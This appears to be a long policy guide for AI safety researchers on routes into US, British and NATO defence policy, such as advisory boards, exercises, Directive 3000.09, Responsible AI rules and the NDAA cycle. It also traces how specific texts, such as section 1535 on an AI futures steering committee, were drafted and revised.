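The best-known RAND safety study that led to new hardware was *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, which Fred Iklé completed for the US Air Force in 1958 with Gerald Aronson and Albert Madansky. There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, so Iklé had no accident rate to cite. He examined how one might happen, including through mechanical failure, human error or a deliberate act by a disturbed or disobedient person. He proposed safeguards against these causes, including requiring two people for any step that could arm a weapon and fitting a coded lock so that whoever had the weapon couldn't use it without a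 number held by someone else.

The Air Force could introduce a two-person rule by order, because the rule needed only people and procedures. The lock also needed engineers and money, and some officers feared it would fail or cause delay in a war. Engineers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a working device. Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in late 1960 and were alarmed by how poorly American nuclear weapons there were guarded. In June 1962, three years and eight months after Iklé's study, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for US nuclear weapons in NATO.

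Accounts of Iklé's career often credit him with both safeguards. He made the case early, but the order to fit the locks also depended on Sandia's device and on legislators who had seen the problem for themselves, so it's hard to say how much his study contributed. The commissioned route clearly gave him access to classified material on weapon safety, because he worked for the Air Force's own research contractor. It also brought the study to the service that controlled the procedures, but that service couldn't decide on the locks alone.

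With AI, a commander's order would probably again take effect sooner than a technical safeguard in the software, because the technical safeguard needs a budget and a contract.

### Advisory boards

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to control how agencies use panels of outsiders. An agency must give each committee a charter, choose a fairly balanced membership, assign a federal officer to oversee it and announce its meetings in advance. Meetings are open to the public unless the agency has legal grounds to close them. The department or Congress usually sets the question, and the members hear evidence, vote on findings and send their advice to officials.

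For ten years the Defense Department had two boards that an AI researcher might have wanted to reach. According to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*, the Defense Innovation Board was created in 2016, drew members from technology and finance, and held public meetings. The department's AI ethics principles began as that board's advice. The Defense Science Board was about 70 years old, met in private and mostly wrote reports on specific problems, such as how to reform testing.

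On 29 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered their merger into the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) attributes the merger to indecisive, overlapping groups that had delayed results for the armed forces. The new board has experts on autonomy, testing and neural networks. A former senior defence official told Defense One that its members were all white and mostly male, and that this would weaken its credibility with the public.

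The announcement left open whether the new board would meet in public. The board held a closed meeting from 12 to 14 May 2026, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, after consulting the department's lawyers, decided in writing to close it because classified material would come up throughout the discussion. The board met to discuss whether to add a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll to the department's main group of test ranges, a question that came from the NDAA for fiscal year 2025. The board may still meet in public, but anyone hoping to hear it discuss AI can't count on it being as open as the old Defense Innovation Board.

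An outsider can still send the board a written statement at any time. If it arrives less than three days before a meeting, the members may not see it until after the meeting. The department published the notice of the May meeting 29 days ahead, which is enough time to write a short statement but not to do new research. Statements become public documents, so they can't contain a supplier's secrets. Someone who submits a statement to a closed meeting may never learn whether it changed anyone's mind.

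A board suits a broad question that no single office can answer, such as whether the department tests AI systems realistically enough. It's a poor place to send a finding about one detector, unless the finding illustrates a problem that affects many programmes.

### Exercises

A policy exercise lets officials practise a decision before they have to make it. Researchers write a scenario, invite players and give them new information in stages. They then publish what they learned, usually without naming who said what. The session is short, but designing it and writing it up can take months.

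RAND's centre has run hundreds of its "Day After" AGI games for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players advised the US president in a discussion led by somebody acting as the National Security Advisor. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading US AI company had asked for government support after passing a performance threshold that it claimed amounted to AGI.

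The players had to judge whether either claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to track advanced AI at home and abroad, and to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would give a country a lasting advantage. They also wanted a framework for dealing with AI companies. Many called for capital investment and looser energy rules, and some saw a case for giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

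The players' recommendations varied with their beliefs about AGI. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity favoured speeding up American work or countering China's. Those who worried more about the dangers were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive lead wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

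These results are better evidence of what officials would need to know than of what a government would do. The scenario included a rival and a 12-month deadline, and players might have reached different conclusions if the crisis had begun with an accident at an American company. Their demand for a way to check technical claims seems to depend less on the scenario, because players on both sides of the argument about China needed one.

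Exercises can also show officers a specific failure that safety research has identified. An organiser could give players a report from a target-recognition system and reveal afterwards that the system had confused two types of vehicle under netting. Officers might remember that better than a test score. But people can enjoy an exercise and learn little from it, so an organiser who wants evidence of an effect should ask the players to make a similar decision before the exercise and again some months later.

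### People who move between research and government

A secondment puts a researcher in the office where officials write policy. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, FFRDCs and some other non-profit organisations for up to two years, extendable by two more. The agency and the researcher's employer agree on the job and on who pays the salary. The researcher can explain a finding while colleagues are still drafting and the text is easy to change, but works to the agency's priorities and must follow federal ethics rules.

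Fellowships offer a similar route to people who may have no such employer. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, for example, has long placed scientists in federal offices for a year at a time. A year is short for defence work, because a security clearance and a new directive can each take months. A fellow is therefore more likely to influence a document already under way than to start a new one.

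In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. Three were serving executives at Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, and the fourth was a former head of research at OpenAI. They know how the technology works and how companies build it, which few career officers do. But the companies sell AI to the government or may want to, so the Army has to keep the executives away from decisions that could benefit their employers, which may also exclude them from some of the subjects they know best.

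Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, offer a general explanation for this difficulty. They argue that a state can't both get the most out of private experts and keep the most control over them, because close control weakens the independent expertise that made them useful. They use this trade-off to explain why US policy on autonomous weapons has moved between collaboration with companies, light regulation, building expertise inside government and strict regulation. They expect more reforms because each arrangement leaves policymakers dissatisfied.

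Their theory is about companies that develop technology, so it may fit advisers less well, but it does seem to describe the part-time commissions, which put executives under military authority for a few weeks a year and leave them in their companies for the rest. The FFRDC is an older attempt at the same compromise. Its long agreements and special access are supposed to produce researchers who know the sponsor well and still give it unwelcome advice.

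### The restrictions on think-tank events

Conferences gave researchers with no contract or clearance a chance to question officials. In July 2025 the Defense Department withdrew its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum, a prominent national security conference, citing the "evil of globalism". *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (Axios) reports that the department suspended officials' participation in think-tank events more widely days later. *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that the department's spokesman described a review, in which its public affairs office would vet every event that invited defence officials. Vetting would still let researchers question officials at events the department approved, which a suspension would not.

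The spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to lend its name and credibility to organisations and events that "run counter to the values of this administration". The press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said officials would no longer attend events held by "America Last" organisations. In September 2025 Hegseth signed a memo that turned the summer's review into lasting policy on conferences and interviews. Axios' *The Pentagon's bunker mentality* quotes his complaint that past appearances "tended to canalize toward certain types of institutions".

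Two former Pentagon spokespeople criticised the changes. Price Floyd told Axios that the department was reducing the reach of its message and leaving companies unsure which events to attend. Sabrina Singh, who served under President Biden, said officials who speak only to friendly outlets neglect the many people abroad who take guidance from what the United States says.

Hegseth was right that the range of hosts was narrow. Much of the discussion took place at a few Washington institutions, and computer scientists elsewhere had little chance of meeting a general. But vetting hosts for agreement with the administration won't necessarily give officials access to a wider range of technical expertise, and may narrow that range if it excludes knowledgeable organisations that also publish criticism.

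The department doesn't appear to have withdrawn the memo, so organisers in late 2026 should assume that an official needs approval before accepting an invitation and the department may cancel at short notice. The public accounts describe limits on events and interviews but no ban on reading outside research, commissioning a study or receiving a statement to an advisory board, so those routes matter more than they did before July 2025.

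### Choosing a route

The table compares how the routes usually work in the United States. The times are approximate, and a determined senior official can shorten most of them.

| Route | Access to secret data | Speed | What the public sees | Main limit on independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC study | High | A few months to more than a year | What the department clears | The sponsor chooses the question and decides on renewal |
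| Self-directed or grant-funded study | Low | The researchers set the pace | Whatever the researchers publish | Funders influence which projects go ahead |
| Research under a broad agency announcement | Usually low | Often more than a year, including the wait for money | Usually the results, within the contract's limits | The agency chooses the subject |
| Advisory board | High for members, none for people who send statements | Months to more than a year | Notices and statements; the discussion only if the meeting is open | The department appoints the members |
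| Policy exercise | Usually low | Hours to play, months to prepare | Often a summary without names | The organisers write the scenario |
| Secondment or fellowship | High, with a clearance | Fast once the researcher is in post | Very little | The researcher works to the agency's priorities |
| Think-tank event | None | Weeks | Nearly everything | The department decides whether its officials attend |

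If a programme manager must decide in March whether to accept a vehicle detector, most of these routes are too slow to start in January. The best chance is a researcher who is already inside, on secondment or at an FFRDC with a suitable project under way, and who can add netting to the trial and see the results. There is more time when the decision is about a general rule for many systems, and a public study can then be worth more than a secret one even though it lacks access.

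Researchers can combine routes, but the order affects how freely they can publish. A researcher who publishes a test method before joining the department lets other people use and criticise it. Once the researcher has seen classified results from the same test, the department may have to review anything they write on the subject, and that requirement can continue after they leave.

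## Getting a finding into defence policy and military doctrine

A researcher who has contacts in a ministry still needs to reach someone there who is revising a document. Directives and doctrine manuals can go unrevised for years before a small team rewrites one over a few months. Research that the team already knows is much more likely to influence the text than research that arrives after other offices have agreed on the wording.

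### How officials write a directive

A US defence directive starts in the office responsible for its subject, called the sponsor. For autonomy in weapons, the sponsor is the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. An official there writes a draft, often with informal help from other offices, and lawyers check it. The sponsor then sends it to the armed services, the Joint Staff, the testing offices and any other affected offices. Each can agree, agree with comments or object, and the sponsor takes objections it can't settle to more senior officials. After a final legal and security check, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs the directive.

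Outsiders don't normally see the draft. They can approach the official who is writing it, or brief an office that will comment on it later. Briefing a commenting office may work better, because the sponsor can ignore a letter from a think tank but has to deal with an objection from DOT&E.

An official revising a paragraph about testing needs a sentence to add to it and a page of evidence to defend that sentence, so a long report is of little use at this stage. A sentence based on the Dutch study of camouflaged vehicles might require testers to use kinds of concealment that the developer has not seen.

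### How officers revise doctrine

The Joint Staff decides that a manual needs revision, partly by asking the people who use it, and assigns the writing to a lead organisation. An author drafts the text, the services and combatant commands comment line by line, and the Joint Staff resolves any disagreements. Only people in these organisations can propose a substantive change, so a researcher needs an officer to propose it for them.

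Officers get ideas from exercises, staff colleges and professional journals as well as from combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He authorised his men to fire on what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, but that a human should still make lethal decisions in close combat.

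His story supports the first claim better than the second, because he used human judgment, had plenty of information and was still wrong. But officers may remember it longer than an error rate. A researcher who wants doctrine to cover over-reliance on machines might do well to write with someone like him.

The Joint Staff revised its manual on targeting in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters read the manual, and NDTV carried their story as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the manual, a human currently initiates an action, but a new chapter on the future of targeting envisages systems in which AI initiates it while a human monitors. The manual also says US forces may need completely autonomous systems. Yet it warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says automation doesn't replace human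 thinking.

Those warnings match the research on automation bias, but nothing public shows that the research led to them. A Joint Staff spokesperson credited a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and a forecast of future conditions. So a researcher who wanted to influence the 2026 text would have needed to take part in such exercises well before outsiders knew a revision was coming.

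The manual calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide them, so they would be an obvious addition to the next revision. Outsiders will find it hard to propose precise wording, because the newest edition they can read dates from 2018.

### Directive 3000.09

On 21 November 2012, Ash Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first US directive on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive aimed to make "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. An account from the time by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, lists some of the causes of failure that the directive was meant to address, most of which safety researchers would recognise. They include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks.

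The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. Designers must make sure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This rule is looser than many people suppose. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop".

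The directive works mainly through procedure. A service that wants a new autonomous weapon must get approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and a finding about camouflage would strengthen that clause.

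Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger in the policy office, led the group that drafted the 2012 text. The group could draw on a good deal of accident research. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries had shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew, which later studies attributed partly to crews' deference to the system's automatic functions. Scharre discussed those cases at length in his book *Army of None* (2018), so they may well have influenced the drafting, though the public record doesn't connect any particular study to a clause.

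Campaigners had almost no chance to influence that version. Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its first major report on the subject, two days before Carter signed, and the Stop Killer Robots coalition launched the following spring.

The 2023 revision was easier to predict because the first version was due for its ten-year update. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who co-wrote the aircraft-identification study of automation bias, ran the office responsible for the revision. He had already said publicly that the basic approach was sound. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023.

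The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The drafters added the department's AI ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to support the senior reviews, but no major new limits. A researcher led the revision and chose to clarify the existing process.

The campaign had ten years to influence this version and didn't get what it wanted. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive still didn't apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. It urged the department to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers, and it also called for national law and a treaty. The Department of Defense claimed a commitment to transparency in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. But when DefenseScoop asked about the reviews for *After 3000.09 update, DOD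 stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the reviews have stopped or changed a weapon.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 the president ordered another update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year after that. It isn't clear from the public record whether the department met the deadline.

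Ninety days is only a little over 60 working days, well short of the department's normal timetable for a substantive change. Officials would have had to start early or cut the coordination short. Either way, research that the drafters hadn't already read was unlikely to matter much. The yearly review is a better opportunity for outsiders because they can prepare for it, but it also gives any official who dislikes a safeguard a regular chance to remove it.

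Readers disagreed about what the memorandum would do. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says it could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the digital-rights group EPIC, calls its assurances about rights and privacy lip service. The memorandum requires the update to the directive to respect the chain of command and to fit a policy that includes both faster adoption and rigorous testing. That wording does not by itself favour either loosening or tightening the directive.

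Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* is a good example of advice for a policy revision that is still under way. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. In the article's hypothetical case, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at one such formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance spotted it, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then search the area for the individual tanks. If they may, the software is making a choice that the operator thought they had already made. The drafters could clarify this with a sentence or two.

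The article's other main proposal is that the directive should cover AI agents that plan operations for a commander. This resembles the amendment on decision-support systems that Rosen and Anderson-Samways want. Getting agreement on it would be much harder, because those systems belong to many offices that have never had to go through a weapons review.

A new office may also have a say. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memo on 30 September 2026 making a small Pentagon office the central organisation for autonomous systems, with influence over investment and a new purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A researcher who once needed to reach the policy office now has reason to talk to both offices.

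### From an advisory board's principles to 64 tasks

The department's AI principles followed a different path, from an advisory board to a series of memos. In 2018, after Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the department's leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose principles for military AI. Over about 15 months, the board's members consulted technical experts, lawyers, officers and critics, held public listening sessions and tested the draft on realistic cases. In October 2019 the board voted for five principles and 12 supporting recommendations, including better testing methods and a yearly conference on AI safety, security and robustness.

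In February 2020 Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the principles in a memorandum, with some edits. The board had wanted the department to "avoid" unintended bias that could harm people, but the final text committed it to "minimize" unintended bias. The board had also wanted people or automatic mechanisms to be able to shut down systems that showed unintended "escalatory" behaviour. The final text kept the ability to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways but dropped the word "escalatory". The board's wording would have been more useful to a researcher who studies whether language models escalate crises.

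In May 2021, under a new president, Hicks reaffirmed the principles and set out six tenets for applying them, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The tenets covered governance, users' trust in the systems, purchasing, military requirements, the workforce, and cooperation with universities, companies and allies. The tenet on trust, which is the closest to safety research, called for training and for a testing framework that included real-time monitoring and measures of how confident an algorithm is in its output.

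Hicks also ordered a working council to turn the tenets into a plan. The resulting Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022 contained 64 "lines of effort", or tasks, each assigned to an office. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by Congress's audit agency, the CDAO provided central guidance, while the services and defence agencies had to carry out their tasks and find the staff and resources for them.

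This arrangement made the plan fragile. An agency could accept a task and then not fund it. The tenet on requirements relied partly on the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which may since have lost its say over the services' own requirements. The tenets also lacked the authority of a formal instruction. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, described them in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* as a memo that signals what the department should implement. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete.

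### What the January 2026 strategy changed

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 kept the term Responsible AI but, according to the GAO, tied it to models free from usage-policy constraints that could limit lawful military applications. The strategy also makes a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it, sets new timelines and calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing.

The earlier principles set standards for the department's own systems, whereas the new definition mostly concerns the limits suppliers may place on how the department uses their models, which was also the subject of its contract dispute with Anthropic. A model with no usage restrictions can still confuse two types of vehicle under netting. Someone raising that problem with an official should cite the principle of reliability or a testing rule, because the official may now associate "Responsible AI"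 with contract disputes.

Hegseth gave the reasoning in a speech at SpaceX that month, quoted by KJZZ. He said that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend.) He also complained of staffing and committee cycles that take months or years.

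There is a good case for this. A commercial model may be out of date before a committee approves it. Soldiers can die because they lack a useful tool, as well as because a tool is faulty. And since no AI system is perfectly aligned, a ministry that insisted on perfect alignment could not buy any.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) that responsible AI should count as the same thing as operationally effective AI. A force learns whether a tool works by testing it, so a force that skips testing may field more tools and fight worse. The Pentagon made a similar argument in 2022, when it presented Responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption.

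The reply is strongest for failures that repeat. A slow approval delays one tool, but a flaw in a model that the whole force uses can appear everywhere at once, and an enemy who discovers it can trigger it deliberately. Nobody can judge whether such a flaw would do more harm than a delay without first testing for it. Hegseth's argument therefore supports cutting the months a draft waits for a committee, but not the tests that would show how imperfect the alignment is.

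### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021, with members from defence, universities, industry and civil society, including critics. The panel helped develop the five principles in the 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and has since reviewed draft policies and real cases. The ministry followed the principles with a binding rule book a little over two years later.

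In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which sets rules for AI across the department. Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, then each named a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains that these officers submit yearly statements backed by evidence that auditors can check. Their job is to make sure that somebody else tests and certifies systems and that serious risks reach senior people.

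The ministry's report also recommends appointing junior Responsible AI officers in individual units to spread guidance and report incidents, and notes that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology had proposed the same thing. Ministries seldom acknowledge outside research so clearly. However, the ministry also credits its own early examples, so the researchers may have supported an idea that officials already liked.

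The British system looks sturdier than the American one, but most of the evidence comes from the ministry, which described its own progress as "formative". Staff could also end up filling in a yearly statement without examining any system closely. The report gives a more balanced account of the problem of speed than Hegseth does. It warns that without good assurance, a force may use a system while it is still unsafe or adopt a sound one too late.

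NATO has less power over its members than a ministry has over its staff. Allies agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021 and revised their AI strategy in July 2024. They also created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which began work in 2023 on a certification standard to help members and companies check systems against the principles. Even a finished standard would bind a member's forces only if that member adopted it.

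The wording also differs between allies. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, compares the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" with "appropriate human oversight" in JSP 936 and with NATO's requirement for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A tester couldn't derive a pass mark from any of these phrases. Research could help give "appropriate" a testable meaning by showing how long operators need to check a target and how often they catch a planted error.

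### International texts

Most international texts on military AI are political commitments with no legal force. One example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states endorsed. It closely follows US policy, with commitments to legal review, testing, training and oversight by senior officials. Researchers can use it to ask an endorsing government what it has done to meet those commitments, but the government need not answer.

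The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) brought more states together, along with companies and academics. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023 and South Korea the second in 2024, where about 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final document. China and the United States did not endorse it, though the United States had backed the first two texts.

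Talks on autonomous weapons continue separately at the United Nations, where campaigners want a treaty. Britain has joined the consensus there on preparing a new instrument, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is the shortest of these texts but may be the most important. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment in 2022, so China's agreement was new.

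Earlier unofficial dialogues may have contributed to the sentence. From 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing brought together former officials and experts from both countries to discuss AI and national security, including the use of AI with nuclear weapons. These meetings let each side learn what the other might accept without committing either government. But the two governments also held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and no public document shows where the sentence came from.

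### Why some texts lasted

The table compares the texts on the features that seem to have mattered most.

| Text | Legal force | Owner | Money | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binds the US department | Under Secretary for Policy | Needs little; existing offices do the reviews | Survived three changes of president; the White House ordered a revision in 2026 |
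| AI principles (2020) | A Secretary's memorandum | The Joint AI Center, then its successor, the CDAO | None of their own | Reaffirmed in 2021; new emphasis in 2026 |
| Tenets and 64 tasks (2021–22) | A memorandum and a plan | The CDAO, with tasks spread across the department | Each organisation finds its own | Many tasks unfinished |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Binds the British ministry's staff | A named senior officer in each organisation | Mostly from existing budgets | Built on a policy from the previous government |
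| Political Declaration (2023) | None | The US State Department | None | US support for similar texts weakened |

Legal force helps a policy last, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the principles and the tenets both came in memorandums and the principles have lasted better. Keeping the principles in place required no resources, while the tenets needed people to carry them out. The council responsible for the tenets did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and according to the GAO, it still has no charter that would require it to meet.

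The owner's rank also matters, because an official lower in the hierarchy will find it harder to make a service finish a task it would rather drop. The CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the department placed the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Directive 3000.09 avoids most of the difficulty of getting services to cooperate because a service that wants its weapon has to go to the reviewers. The directive has also lasted partly because it prohibits so little that few people have a strong reason to abolish it.

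Presidential memorandums can be short-lived. Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, from October 2024, came with a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from critical steps in a decision to use nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum and its guidance less than two years later. By then, Congress had put a policy statement on human action in nuclear decisions into the NDAA for fiscal year 2025. The statement is broadly worded, but a president can't repeal it by memorandum.

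A finding is also more likely to survive if officials from either party can use it. The Trump administration's memorandum requires military AI to be robust, which it defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". The Dutch detector's poor performance under netting is a failure of that kind. An adviser could therefore cite the current president's memorandum when recommending camouflage trials, without asking anyone to defend a policy from the last administration.

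## Getting a finding into defence legislation

Statutes are harder to undo than memorandums, and Congress enacts much of the law on military AI through the NDAA. Because Congress treats the NDAA as a bill it has to pass, members attach many unrelated proposals to it, and a small committee staff has to divide its attention between AI testing and subjects such as shipyards and pay rises.

### Recommendations written as draft law

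The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote many of its recommendations as legal text that a congressional committee could copy into a bill, so a staff member who liked an idea didn't have to work out which law to amend. Congress created the commission in the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, and it ran until 2021 under Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense. It sent Congress batches of recommendations during 2020 and a final report in March 2021.

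Besides its drafting, the commission had the advantage that Congress had asked for its advice and members of Congress had chosen most of its 15 commissioners. An outside researcher can draft in the same way, but without that request from Congress.

The number of recommendations that became law depends on how closely a provision must match a recommendation to count. The commission asked for a steering committee on emerging technology, led jointly by the Deputy Secretary, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a senior intelligence official. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, Congress only allowed the Secretary to create a committee on that subject, which could be counted as either a success or a refusal. Many other recommendations were for the president or the agencies and needed no law, so they don't belong in the total.

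### The yearly cycle

The months below are typical, though the later stages often slip.

| When | What happens in Congress | What a researcher can supply |
|---|---|---|
| January to April | Members and committee staff collect proposals | A page of explanation and a paragraph of draft law |
| May to June | The armed services committees release drafts and vote on changes | New wording for a particular section |
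| July to October | Each chamber debates its bill and votes on floor amendments | A short amendment that members of both parties could sponsor |
| September to December | Committee leaders merge the two bills | A comparison of the two texts and quick answers to staff questions |
| December | Both chambers vote and the president signs | A list of the new deadlines and who must meet them |

The early months matter most because the later ones leave little time. In 2026 the House committee released its draft on 26 May, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*, and voted on it nine days later. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that members considered about 70 amendments in a 14-hour session, an average of at most about 12 minutes each. The Senate committee worked in closed sessions,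 so outsiders there depended entirely on having briefed someone beforehand.

Outside groups approach the early stage differently. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists proposals from March and briefly explains what each would do. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), campaigners urged both committees to guarantee that service members have the final say over lethal autonomous weapons. They cited Vice President Vance's recent remarks in favour of human control, which gave Republicans a reason to listen. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the signers included a former general counsel of the Army and a former Pentagon director of AI policy. A letter like this can persuade a member to act, but staff then need a sentence defining which weapons and decisions the provision covers, and a researcher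 may be better placed than a campaigner to write it.

A committee can also order a study without changing the law. Each committee publishes a report explaining its bill, in which it can request a GAO investigation or direct the department to brief members. This "report language" isn't legally binding, but officials usually comply because the same committee will write next year's bill.

A study might be the best thing to ask for in response to the Dutch finding about camouflaged vehicles. The committee could ask the GAO whether target-recognition programmes test against kinds of concealment that the developer hasn't seen. The auditors could examine test records that no university team would get, and Congress would learn how common the problem is before it wrote a rule. Congress can also order such studies in statute. It ordered a GAO review of munitions in the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, according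 to a news item beside Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

A proposal that is in both chambers' bills may still be left out of the compromise. According to the same outlet's main story, both fiscal 2027 bills would make it easier for the armed services to repair their own equipment, but the House committee's chairman doubted that the reform would reach the final text. Researchers whose proposal is in both bills should therefore keep answering staff questions until the compromise is public.

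### From a bill on artificial general intelligence to section 1535

On 31 July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create a steering committee on AGI. Its text closely resembles section 1535 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the enacted wording in its entry *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

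Both texts put the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs in charge of the committee. Under both, the Secretary must set it up by 1 April 2026, and the Deputy Secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part open to the public. The committee ends on 31 December 2027. The texts differ mostly in what the committee has to do.

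| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Systems that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Policy on future systems | No separate duty | A "proactive policy" for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any existing ones, and for reducing their risks |
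| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical, to prevent misuse and keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical" |
| Human override | Not mentioned | An assessment of effects on commanders, including whether humans can override the AI |
| Money | Required resources, including new methods such as purchase commitments and loans | Broad needs for funding, staff and infrastructure |
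| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

The duties closest to safety research grew between July and December. Researchers who study whether operators can really stop an AI system can now address a question in the statute that wasn't in the original bill.

Dropping the definition of AGI means officials can no longer avoid the work by arguing that no system qualifies. But their policy has to cover systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, which, read literally, excludes each new model as soon as a company finishes it. The committee could therefore meet its duty with a policy that covers only hypothetical systems and leaves out the newest model in service.

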